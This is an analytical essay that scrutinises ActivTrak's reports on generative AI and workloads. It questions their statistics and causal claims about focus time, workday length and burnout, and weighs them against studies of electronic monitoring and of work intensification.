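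Suppose Dana, the payroll analyst, manages six people, works nine hours a day and uses ChatGPT. Her colleague Luis enters invoices, works seven and a half hours a day and doesn't use AI. Dana works 90 minutes longer than Luis, but the comparison would give the same result even if she already worked nine hours a day before ChatGPT existed.

### Why AI users differ to begin with

Leaders and managers use AI more than people with no direct reports, and they tend to have more meetings and messages. Lazer and colleagues found that the time workers say AI saves them rises steeply with education, income and seniority. Altemus wrote that high-performing employees "clearly lead the way" with AI. If they were already doing more than their colleagues, AI users would look busier than non-users even if AI had no effect.

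Work patterns also differ by location. In the March report's location data, people who split a day between home and office had an average workday of 9 hours 45 minutes, an hour longer than in the main sample. Focus efficiency, the share of screen time that counts as focused, was 64% for office-only workers and 56% for remote-first workers. Over the average seven hours of screen time, that difference comes to about 33 minutes of focused time a day. The report doesn't include the share of AI users in each group, but people whose jobs can be done remotely are about twice as likely to use AI as people in other jobs.

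Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing people who have the same employer, job and seniority. The March and summer figures are plain averages without this adjustment.

### Three different figures of 9%

In the March report's best-known comparison, AI users' daily focused time fell 9%, while non-users' hardly changed. The press release gives the fall as 23 minutes a day.

| Result | Whom ActivTrak compared | What the 9% means |
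|---|---|---|
| Focused time down 9% | AI users, alongside non-users | 23 fewer focused minutes a day |
| Focused sessions down 9% | Everyone in the main sample, 2023 with 2025 | The average session was 76 seconds shorter |
| Healthy utilization up 9% | AI users with non-users | More days with productive time near the employer's goal |

Focused sessions got shorter, which Burleigh presented as a result of AI, but total focused time in the main sample fell by only 2%. People must therefore have had slightly more sessions, about 19 a day in 2025, up from 18 in 2023.

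The third figure reflects well on AI. If non-users had 70 healthy days out of 100, AI users would have 9% more, or about 76. They could have had fewer overlong days, fewer short ones or both.

The first figure compares how two groups changed, which makes it the closest thing in the March report to a study with a comparison group. But even if both groups would have changed alike without AI, the figure could measure AI's effect only if the same people stayed in each group. That is doubtful, because the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%, so many people must have moved between groups.

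### 23 minutes for users, 4 minutes overall

The focus result also doesn't seem to match the average for all employees. If 80% of employees lost 23 minutes of focus time and the rest lost none, the average should have fallen by about 18 minutes (0.8 × 23), but the report gives a fall of 4 minutes.

The growing number of AI users could explain the gap only if users had started with much more focused time than non-users. Suppose users averaged 280 focused minutes a day in 2023 and non-users 227. Users could then lose 23 minutes while the overall average fell by only 4, because so many people had moved into the group with more focused time. But a year earlier, ActivTrak (2025) reported that AI users had 27 fewer focused minutes a day than non-users. If that difference already existed in 2023, the overall average should have fallen by about 26 minutes.

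The March report doesn't give a period for the focus result, so assuming a different one might help. If the 23 minutes were lost between 2024 and 2025 alone, the average must have risen by about 14 minutes in 2024 before falling by 18. Focus efficiency was declining throughout, so people would have needed about half an hour more screen time in 2024 than in 2023, and nothing in the report suggests such a jump.

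Two other explanations fit the numbers better:

- **The loss came when people adopted AI.** People who already used AI in 2023 might have lost their 23 minutes before or during that year. Only the 27% of employees who started later would then pull the average down, by about 6 minutes, which is close to 4. The wording of the press release fits this reading, because the 23 minutes come straight after the results "after AI adoption". However, non-users have no adoption date, so the Lab would have had to choose one for them.
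- **"AI users" meant a smaller group.** A loss of 23 minutes among 17% of employees would lower the average by 4 minutes. In the summer analysis, about 16% of people were in stages 2 and 3, the more regular users.

Turnover in the main sample could also have hidden part of a real decline, if new arrivals had more focused time than the people they replaced. The 9% figure may well be accurate for some group of AI users, but it can't be accurate for four-fifths of the workforce over the same three years unless AI users started out much more focused than everyone else.

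ActivTrak's software could also record a loss of this size without much change in how people work. If someone moving between a spreadsheet and a document stops to ask ChatGPT a question, the software records an attention shift because ChatGPT is a third application, and it counts up to three minutes as multitasking. Eight such questions a day could shift up to 24 minutes from focused time to multitasking. At half a minute each, the questions would take four minutes, about as long as the average AI user in the main sample spent in AI tools.

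That would be a real effect of AI on the measurement, though a half-minute interruption hardly makes Dana lose three minutes of thought every time. ActivTrak was also unsure how to interpret the decline in focus. It suggested in its summary of the report that AI might be taking over some of the thinking people used to do in focused time, or might be making them shift attention more often. In the randomized Copilot trial, by contrast, people offered AI gained concentration time, although Microsoft measured it differently.

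### The "sweet spot"

The March report also compares AI users with one another. People in the "sweet spot", who spent 7% to 10% of their hours in AI tools, had the highest productivity of any group, at 95%. ActivTrak suggests that organizations aim for this range.

"Productivity" here means productive time divided by screen time, so it doesn't measure what people produce. Someone who worked in a spreadsheet all day would score 100% even if the work was useless.

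The main sample's average was also 95%, and ActivTrak reports that it stayed there from 2023 to 2025. Both 95% figures are rounded, so people in the sweet spot scored at most one percentage point above the average, or about four minutes a day. The best group can be this close to the average only if most other people are close to it too, or if non-users score at least as high as the best AI users. ActivTrak didn't publish the other groups' scores.

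Part of this small advantage could exist only because the software normally counts time in AI tools as productive. Suppose 94.5% of Luis's screen time counts as productive. He then starts spending 8.5% of it in ChatGPT and divides the rest as before. His score rises to 95% whether or not ChatGPT helps him.

ActivTrak says that people who used AI even more scored lower, which this can't explain. But very heavy users may have different jobs, and their scores could be only slightly lower than those of people in the sweet spot. This evidence gives employers little reason to aim for 8% instead of 4% or 12%.

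### The summer analysis: 17 more productive minutes

In the summer analysis, the Lab followed the same 120,620 people throughout, so people joining or leaving couldn't change the averages, as they could in the main sample.

AI users had 17 more productive minutes a day than non-users, or about 4.5% more. This lead stayed stable over the three quarters, which Altemus took as proof that the gains from AI are "structural rather than temporary".

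A stable gap is evidence against the idea that people work more for a few weeks because a tool is new. But we would also expect a stable gap if AI users simply had busier jobs. If AI were causing the extra minutes, the gap might well have grown as people used it more, since the number of people in stage 3, the deepest level of use, rose 36% in the last of the three quarters.

Productive time also includes time in AI tools. Someone in stage 2 or 3 who spends just over 10% of a productive day using AI logs about 40 minutes in those tools. An AI user could therefore spend less time than a non-user on other productive work and still record 17 more minutes of productive time.

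The Lab already had data it could have used to test whether AI caused the extra 17 minutes. If AI did, people who stopped using it should have lost some of that time, and people who started should have gained some. About 18% of AI users in one quarter, roughly 9,000 people, no longer used AI in the next. They might also have changed jobs, but following them over time would still be more informative than comparing them with other people.

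### Shorter days for the deepest users

In the summer analysis, people in stage 3 had workdays 19 minutes shorter, on average, than people in stage 2. Altemus put this under the heading "Deep integration drives shorter workdays". ActivTrak was more careful in its press release, writing only that deep integration "may correlate" with efficiency.

Both compare one group of AI users with another, and neither gives a workday span for non-users, so the result doesn't show that deep AI users work shorter days than non-users.

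The workday spans are also strangely short. AI users as a whole averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time, which would leave only 12 minutes of stage 3's average workday of 6 hours 46 minutes for lunch, breaks and everything else. In the March report, the average workday was more than two hours longer than average productive time. Perhaps people in stage 3 logged much less productive time than other AI users. The Lab may also have included brief weekend logins when averaging workday spans but excluded them when averaging productive time. The press release warns readers to compare its metrics only within the same report, not with figures published earlier or at the same time.

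ActivTrak's own executives drew different lessons from these data. The share of people with healthy utilization, which the press release describes as 4 to 9 productive hours a day, was as follows:

| Group | Healthy utilization |
|---|---|
| Stage 0, no AI use | 69.2% |
| Stage 2, task execution | 75% |
| Stage 3, workflow integration | 69.4% |

Altemus argued that stage 3's score, together with its shorter days, "strongly signals" real efficiency. Farris, the chief executive, saw the same score as a drop of about five points from stage 2. She warned that pushing everyone to the deepest level might lock them into AI use "where productivity gains stall out and costs exceed benefits". The figures fit either view, because four and nine hours of work are both healthy by this measure, and a person can fall outside the healthy range by working too little or too much.

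Only about 70% of people in stage 3 were still there a quarter later, though Farris also wrote that almost no one who "goes deep" with AI comes back. Since the group still grew from 1,739 people to 2,369, nearly half of its members in the second quarter of 2026 must have been new. Many of them had presumably come from stage 2, so the Lab could check whether their days got shorter when they moved up, which would be much better evidence for "drives".

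### The October report: up to 90 minutes longer

Among the 9,140 knowledge workers in the October report, people who didn't use AI averaged 7.6 hours between their first and last activity of the day. The averages for people who did use it were between 8.4 and 9.1 hours, or 48 to 90 minutes longer. Most headlines used the 90-minute figure.

They also tended to present a difference between people as a change over time. *The goal can't simply be AI usage* (Moore, 2026), on the technology site TechRadar, described AI users in its headline as "working up to 90 minutes extra every day". *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) also suggested that workers forced to use AI were becoming less efficient over time. The October comparison of workday spans doesn't measure efficiency or show that anyone's day got longer.

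ActivTrak encouraged the causal reading. Gabriela Mauch said in the press release that AI "contributes to longer workdays, more application switching and shorter focus sessions". In *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, Gil (2026) quoted her but pointed out that people who already worked long hours might be more likely to adopt AI. Patel made the same point and noted that a workday span isn't the same as hours of active work.

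Part-time work alone could create much of the gap. If a fifth of non-users work four-hour days and the rest work 8.5 hours, non-users average 7.6 hours, even though most of them work as long as many AI users. Part-time workers also have less time to reach the 45 minutes and five sessions that define a heavy user.

It isn't clear which AI users had the longest days. Wilkins gives the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users, while Gil and Patel give it to AI users in general. The report's figures on after-hours work offer a clue. Heavy users did 18 more minutes of it than non-users, and it made up 32.3% of their workday, compared with 31.9% for non-users. If those percentages refer to the workday span, the calculation is:

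- Non-users: 31.9% of 7.6 hours is about 2 hours 25 minutes after hours.
- Heavy users: 18 minutes more is about 2 hours 43 minutes.
- If 2 hours 43 minutes is 32.3% of the workday, the workday is about 8.4 hours.

So heavy users seem to be at the bottom of the range, which would mean lighter users had the 9.1-hour days. If heavy users had worked 9.1-hour days, the after-hours difference would have been about 31 minutes instead of 18. This calculation doesn't work if the percentages refer to active time instead. Either way, the after-hours figures are odd, because they imply that even non-users spend almost a third of their day outside scheduled hours. The schedules in the software may not match the hours people have agreed to work.

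If heavy users do have the shorter days, hours don't simply rise with AI use. That would weaken the argument that AI itself adds the time, although heavy users could be saving time that lighter users don't.

The other October results are weaker than they appear. Heavy users switched applications 15.2% more often than non-users, but the difference was between 1.1 and 0.95 times an hour, or about one extra switch every seven hours. People who used AI built into their main applications switched only 0.6 times an hour, less often than non-users, while those who used AI in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times an hour. The kind of tool seems to matter more than whether someone uses AI, unless the two groups of AI users also do different jobs.

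Heavy users' focus sessions averaged 37.8 minutes, 22% shorter than light users' 48.2 minutes. Again, both groups used AI. Both averages are about three to four times the 13-minute average in the March report, so the Lab must have changed its definition of a focus session or studied a very different group.

### How workdays became both shorter and longer

By the end of October 2026, ActivTrak had published four results about the length of the workday that seemed to point in opposite directions.

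| Report | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI users with non-users | 8 minutes longer |
| March 2026 | Everyone in the main sample, 2023 with 2025 | 9 minutes shorter |
| July 2026 | Deepest AI users with moderate users | 19 minutes shorter |
| October 2026 | AI users with non-users | 48 to 90 minutes longer |

All four can be true. The average workday can shrink while AI users still work longer than non-users. The heaviest users can also have shorter days than moderate users but longer days than non-users. The October figures may show this pattern, if heavy users are the ones at 8.4 hours.

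The first and last rows are harder to reconcile because they compare the same two kinds of people. In the 2025 report, AI users' workdays were only 8 minutes longer than non-users'. The October gap is at least six times as large. The effect could have grown, because AI tools changed a great deal in between and some people use them much more. But the October sample was also far smaller and limited to knowledge workers, the Lab had changed how it grouped users, and at least some of its measures seem to have changed.

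## Whether more recorded activity means a heavier workload

ActivTrak's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads" rests on three premises:

1. Recorded time rose in every measured category after people adopted AI.
2. AI caused the rise.
3. Recorded time measures workload.

ActivTrak's comparisons haven't established that AI caused the rise in recorded activity, and even if it did, people could have less work to do than before. Suppose AI halves the time Dana, the invented payroll analyst, needs to close the monthly payroll, and she spends some of the spare hours answering emails she used to ignore. AI has then increased her email time even though she has less work to do.

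### Time, workload, effort, output and quality

Dana's week at work has at least five sides that someone could try to measure:

- **Time logged** is the number of minutes the software counts, such as six hours in work applications on Tuesday.
- **Workload** is how much she has to do, such as 300 payslips by Friday.
- **Effort** is how hard the work is for her, including the concentration it takes to spot a wrong tax code.
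- **Output** is what she finishes.
- **Quality** is how good it is, such as the share of payslips without mistakes.

ActivTrak's software records only the time people spend. In a stable job, that can be a fair guide to workload. If every payslip takes Dana about as long as it did last year and her logged time has doubled, she probably has about twice as many payslips. But AI changes how long each payslip takes, so logged time can fail as a measure of AI's effect on workload, even if it works well enough for comparing one March with the next.

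In the March report, ActivTrak also interprets increases in recorded time in two different ways. When productive time rose 5% in the main sample while the workday got shorter, it called the result "more output in less time". When time in email and chat rose in the before-and-after subset, it said AI had failed to reduce workloads. More minutes in Outlook could mean more output, more work to do or slower work, and the report includes no measure of output or workload that could distinguish between these.

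### Emails, thinking, checking and looking busy

Suppose Dana writes 20 emails a day at three minutes each. With AI she writes twice as many in half the time per email, so she still spends an hour and the software records no change in her writing time. For that time to rise by the published 104%, she would have to send about 82 emails a day, four times as many as before. Her own workload has grown only if someone now expects the extra emails, but her colleagues' workload has grown either way because they have to read them.

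The Donut's *AI is making work more intense, research shows* (2026) says the study found that faster drafting led to more emails, but ActivTrak's report contains no drafting speeds or email counts. People could instead have spent longer on the same number of emails. Farris, ActivTrak's chief executive, wrote that the company's employees had routinely used AI to rewrite customer emails, which might improve the emails without adding any.

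Time away from the screen causes the opposite error. If Dana spends an hour at a whiteboard working out why the overtime totals don't match, the software counts five minutes at most, though it may be her hardest hour of the week. Other monitoring software has had the same problem. According to Becker's *UnitedHealth Group, Allina Health criticized for digital employee monitoring practices*, a UnitedHealth employee told *The New York Times* that the company's system marked social workers and therapists "idle", and then "derelict", while they were talking to patients in person. Jodi Kantor, a *Times* reporter, told Marketplace (2022) that these workers were "doing the most important parts of their jobs". ActivTrak's calendar integration would record a scheduled appointment, but it would miss Dana's unscheduled hour at the whiteboard.

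AI can also replace easy work with hard work. Say Dana used to take three hours to write a report, and now spends 20 minutes getting a draft from AI and two hours checking it. She saves 40 minutes, but may be more tired at the end. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI". This person felt accountable for the result, so they went through it line by line.

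Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Relief*, surveyed 44 software practitioners at nine organisations. Respondents said they saved time but also spent effort giving the AI context, writing prompts, and reviewing and correcting the results. The researchers asked about mental workload directly but couldn't determine whether the total had gone up or down. Recorded minutes are an even worse guide, because checking is mostly reading, much of which the software doesn't count. If Dana prints the draft and checks it on paper, the software records almost none of her two hours.

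Finally, people can log time without working. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* gives the example of an employee who occasionally taps the keyboard while reading a book at lunch. The tapping adds active minutes in whatever application is open but produces no output.

### What logs capture better than surveys

Surveys have their own problems, some of them worse. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what people said they used AI chatbots for with their chat histories. Only 12 of 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked subjective, personal questions. When they ranked any other kind of use in their top three, it was actually in their bottom three 40% of the time.

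A log is usually a better source than a survey for when people work and how often they switch between applications. People are unlikely to remember accurately how often they checked their email on a Tuesday in March. ActivTrak's software can record that an employee opened ChatGPT for four minutes at 9:14 p.m., then went to Outlook and back again. She might never mention this in a survey, because she has forgotten it or doesn't think of it as work.

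Activity logs are limited in how well they show what the activity was for. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared logs from the programs developers use to write code with the developers' answers to a survey. Typing increased almost eight times as fast among AI users as among non-users, and deletions increased about 13 times as fast. The developers might have been producing more software, or typing more and throwing more of it away. The number of debugging sessions didn't change significantly among AI users. The study treats the logs as evidence of what developers do and the survey answers as evidence of what they recognize.

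ActivTrak's records omit phone calls and unscheduled conversations. At the basic level of detail, they also don't include what people wrote, how difficult it was or whether it achieved anything.

Managers can mark certain categories in ActivTrak as "core", meaning critical to their team's success, and the software then divides productive time into core and non-core. If AI had moved people from administrative chores to core work, their jobs could have improved a great deal without any fall in productive time. The March report doesn't include this split, so it can't show whether Newport is right to worry that AI, like email before it, will make people busier without increasing their high-value output.

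Another way to find out whether Dana has too much to do is to ask her. She might misjudge how many minutes she spends working, but she knows whether there is a pile of unfinished payslips on her desk. ActivTrak ran a survey for the report, but the published results cover how its customers manage AI, not whether their employees feel overloaded.

### How monitoring affects people

If tracking made people work more or better, ActivTrak's records might be a poor guide to how AI affects people whose employers don't track them.

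Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, led a 2022 meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies of monitoring. It covered more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police patrols. According to Scientific American, it found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but monitoring of any kind tended to increase stress.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached much the same result from 70 samples. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

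| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working less | 0.09 |

These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. But the averages may hide larger effects that cancel out, as König (2024) suggested in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review of the field. Monitoring might push some people to work harder and make others resentful. Siegel and colleagues also found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction, and ActivTrak lets employers set such a target, a daily goal for productive hours.

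Experiments can separate the effect of monitoring from the kind of workplace that chooses it. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly varied whether online freelancers worked under surveillance and whether managers justified the decision by citing the workers' earlier performance. Surveillance had no significant effect on average, but leaving the decision unexplained reduced output. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that the trial had 434 participants, and that weaker performers who had to keep the software without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off. Strong performers who could turn it off, also without an explanation, produced 17% less than those who had to keep it.

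In another field experiment with remote workers, *Adverse Effects of Monitoring*, Herz and Zihlmann reported that monitoring lowered average performance, mostly on challenging tasks and particularly among people motivated by the work itself. It also reduced the number of high performers.

None of this rules out an effect on recorded activity, which is easier to change than performance. Electronically monitored truck drivers in a 2020 study, also described by Scientific American, were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours, which their employers were tracking, but more likely to crash.

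König told Scientific American that workers may briefly try harder after a tracker is installed, then go back to their usual routines. This could bias ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison if some people were still trying harder early in the "before" period, because their activity would tend to decline afterwards. That decline would make AI appear to reduce work, so it can't explain the increases ActivTrak found.

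A more serious possibility is that monitoring changes what people do with the time AI saves them. If Dana finishes her work at three o'clock and nobody is tracking her hours, she can take a long coffee break. If her employer expects seven productive hours a day, she has a reason to find something else to do in Outlook. Her recorded time might then stay the same or rise because of both AI and ActivTrak's monitoring. A before-and-after comparison can't remove this effect, because the effect starts only when AI frees up time. No study cited here has tested whether this happens.

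### The case that AI intensifies work

Researchers use the term "work intensification" for fitting more tasks or effort into the same working hours. Gabriela Mauch gives a similar account, in which other work takes up the capacity AI frees. Landymore quotes her as adding, "that's where the creep is likely to happen". In the March press release, she said AI was increasing "the speed and density of how work happens".

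ActivTrak's main sample offers some support for the word "density". Average productive time rose from 71% of the average workday in 2023 to 76% in 2025, so people had less uncounted time between their first and last activity. That could mean fewer breaks, or fewer phone calls and face-to-face conversations. Like the sample's other trends, the change may have little to do with AI.

The best evidence for intensification comes from direct observation of an American technology company with about 200 employees, in a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the study ran from April to December 2025, with observation on site two days a week. Ye sat in on meetings and conversations, and interviewed more than 40 people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. She asked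 them to describe their work and what had changed since AI arrived. The company gave its staff broad access to AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for Berkeley's Haas School of Business, that the researchers had started without a hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. They observed three kinds of intensification:

- **A wider job.** People took on tasks that colleagues would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted.
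- **Fewer pauses.** Starting a task had become so easy that people sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening.
- **More work at once.** People let AI run in the background while they reviewed code or attended meetings, and some supervised several AI agents at the same time.

Ye also described how the extra work could become permanent. People do more because AI makes it possible and often enjoyable. Others then come to expect the higher output, so people have to keep doing more. Employees talked about momentum and new abilities in the moment, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one employee who had expected to save time and work less, but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

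Other research supports the part about expectations, though more strongly in some countries than in others. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public employees in several countries. About 80% of AI users said it made them more productive, and about 30% said it had increased how much others expected of them. In South Africa more than half reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in Britain, the European Union and the United States. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, said, "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". Another had taken over data science work after AI-related layoffs. Others said AI had made their jobs easier or had never made them harder.

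The Berkeley study shows in detail how AI can add work, which ActivTrak's percentages can't show. Some of the largest percentage increases might come from employees taking on more kinds of tasks. If an employee had hardly ever used an analytics program and now makes her own charts with AI's help, her time in analytics programs could rise several hundred percent.

But Dana's new charts may have been someone else's job. If her colleague Luis used to spend an hour a week on them and Dana now does them in half an hour, her weekly workload has risen by 30 minutes and the team's has fallen by 30. If Luis doesn't use AI, a study that follows only adopters, like ActivTrak's, would include her extra half hour but not his saved hour. AI's effect on workload can therefore differ for the person, the team and the company.

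The Berkeley research is still in progress, covers one technology company and has no comparison group. The staff there may have been unusually keen on AI. Some were running several agents at once, whereas the average AI user in ActivTrak's main sample spent about four minutes a day in AI tools. The Berkeley study makes Mauch's account more believable, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened to the 10,584 people in the subset.

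### The Korean survey

Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, found the opposite of workload creep in a survey of 5,512 workers in Korea between 19 May and 17 June 2025. They asked for each person's total hours and the hours actually spent working, excluding breaks and idle time. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took. They also rated their current output on a scale where 100 was their output before AI.

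The 3.8% reduction in working time applies to people who had used AI for work in the previous week, 37.4% of the sample. Across all workers, the reduction was 1.4%. About half of AI users saved little or no time, a small group saved more than 20%, and a few needed more time than before.

Suh and Oh concluded that the saved time had mainly become leisure at work, whose share of users' time rose by 1.3 percentage points. Their reason was that the correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). If people had used the saved time to do more of the same work, those who saved the most should generally have reported the largest gains in output.

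That conclusion may be too strong. For someone who actively works seven hours of an eight-hour day, a 3.8% saving is 16 minutes, while 1.3% of the whole day is only about six. The person could have used the other ten minutes to leave earlier or, as Mauch would predict, to do tasks that weren't on their list. Memory errors also push a correlation towards zero, and people struggle to estimate what their output would be without AI. More than a third of users (36.1%) reported producing less than before, which suggests that some were still learning to use AI or found the question confusing.

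Even so, ActivTrak's software can easily miss the kind of relief that the survey identifies. Say Dana takes her 16 minutes as four four-minute breaks, looking at her phone with a spreadsheet open on her computer. The software counts all 16 minutes as productive, so her recorded productive time doesn't fall. If she takes a single 16-minute walk instead, the software still counts the first five minutes, so her recorded productive time falls by 11 minutes. In both cases, she has less work to do and more time to rest.

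So the lack of any decrease in the log isn't good evidence that AI has failed to lighten anyone's work. But undetected leisure can't explain why email time would double, because it would leave the totals roughly unchanged.

The Korean and Berkeley findings could both be right. Salaried staff with fixed duties may rest when they finish early, while ambitious people at a technology company may start something new. Monitoring may also contribute to the difference, since a representative sample of Korean workers presumably includes many people who can take a break without their employer's software recording it.

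### Fewer people at risk of burnout, more underused

ActivTrak does publish something it treats as a measure of workload, the utilization categories shown on a dashboard described in ActivTrak's *Workload Balance*. By this measure, the period in which AI use spread was a good one for overworked employees:

| Share of employees in the main sample | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overutilized | 12% | 7% |
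| Healthy | 66% | 75% |
| Underutilized | 22% | 18% |
| At risk of burnout | About 6% | 5% |
| At risk of disengagement | 19% | 23% |

(The 2023 figure for burnout is a calculation from the published fall of 22%. A company blog post, ActivTrak's *ISMG Podcast Interview*, mistakenly says burnout risk has dropped *to* 22%.)

ActivTrak assessed the risk of burnout and disengagement only by comparing people's productive hours with their employer's goal, not by measuring how they felt. The report's glossary defines someone as at risk of burnout if they are overutilized more than 75% of the time over a year, and at risk of disengagement if they are underutilized that often. In *Part 5* of her guide to the findings, Altemus describes overutilized employees as people who "skip breaks and carry heavy workloads", but the definition includes neither breaks nor workloads.

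The results for education show that the labels can mislead. ActivTrak put 64% of education employees at risk of disengagement, nearly three times the average, and described such employees as "chronically under-challenged". A teacher who gives lessons for five hours and then spends three hours marking on a computer would count as underutilized under the default seven-hour goal. The report doesn't break education down by job, but many of these employees are more likely to be working away from their computers than to have too little to do.

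The two figures for underuse are also hard to reconcile. If 23% of employees were underutilized more than 75% of the time, they alone would bring the average share of underutilized employees to at least 17%. The published share is 18%, so everyone else could have been underutilized for only a few days a year on average. The figures may cover different periods. In *Part 4*, Altemus tells customers to compare the 18% with their last 90 days, whereas the 23% covers a year.

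These results are a problem for ActivTrak's argument whether or not productive hours are a good measure of workload. If they are, fewer people were overloaded in 2025 than in 2023, and AI users had more healthy days than non-users. If they aren't, more minutes in email don't rule out a fall in workloads. ActivTrak could reply that averages rose while extremes became rarer, which is consistent with the table and with the 5% rise in productive time, but that would mean a modest increase in workload with less overwork.

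ActivTrak's explanations are hard to reconcile. The March report states that there is "no evidence that AI frees capacity", yet its section on disengagement refers to "freed-up capacity" that turns into disengagement when managers don't redirect it. The report also states that AI is adding to workloads "rather than redistributing them", while Altemus describes underuse as growing "as AI usage increases and workloads are redistributed".

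AI probably isn't the main reason for that growth. In 2024 ActivTrak reported that 20% of employees were disengaged because they were continually underused, up 67% from 2021, which implies about 12% in 2021. Most of the increase therefore came before AI tools took up 1% of recorded time. In the same release, ActivTrak reported that burnout was already declining and that AI had "no apparent impact on productivity" in a comparison of users and non-users.
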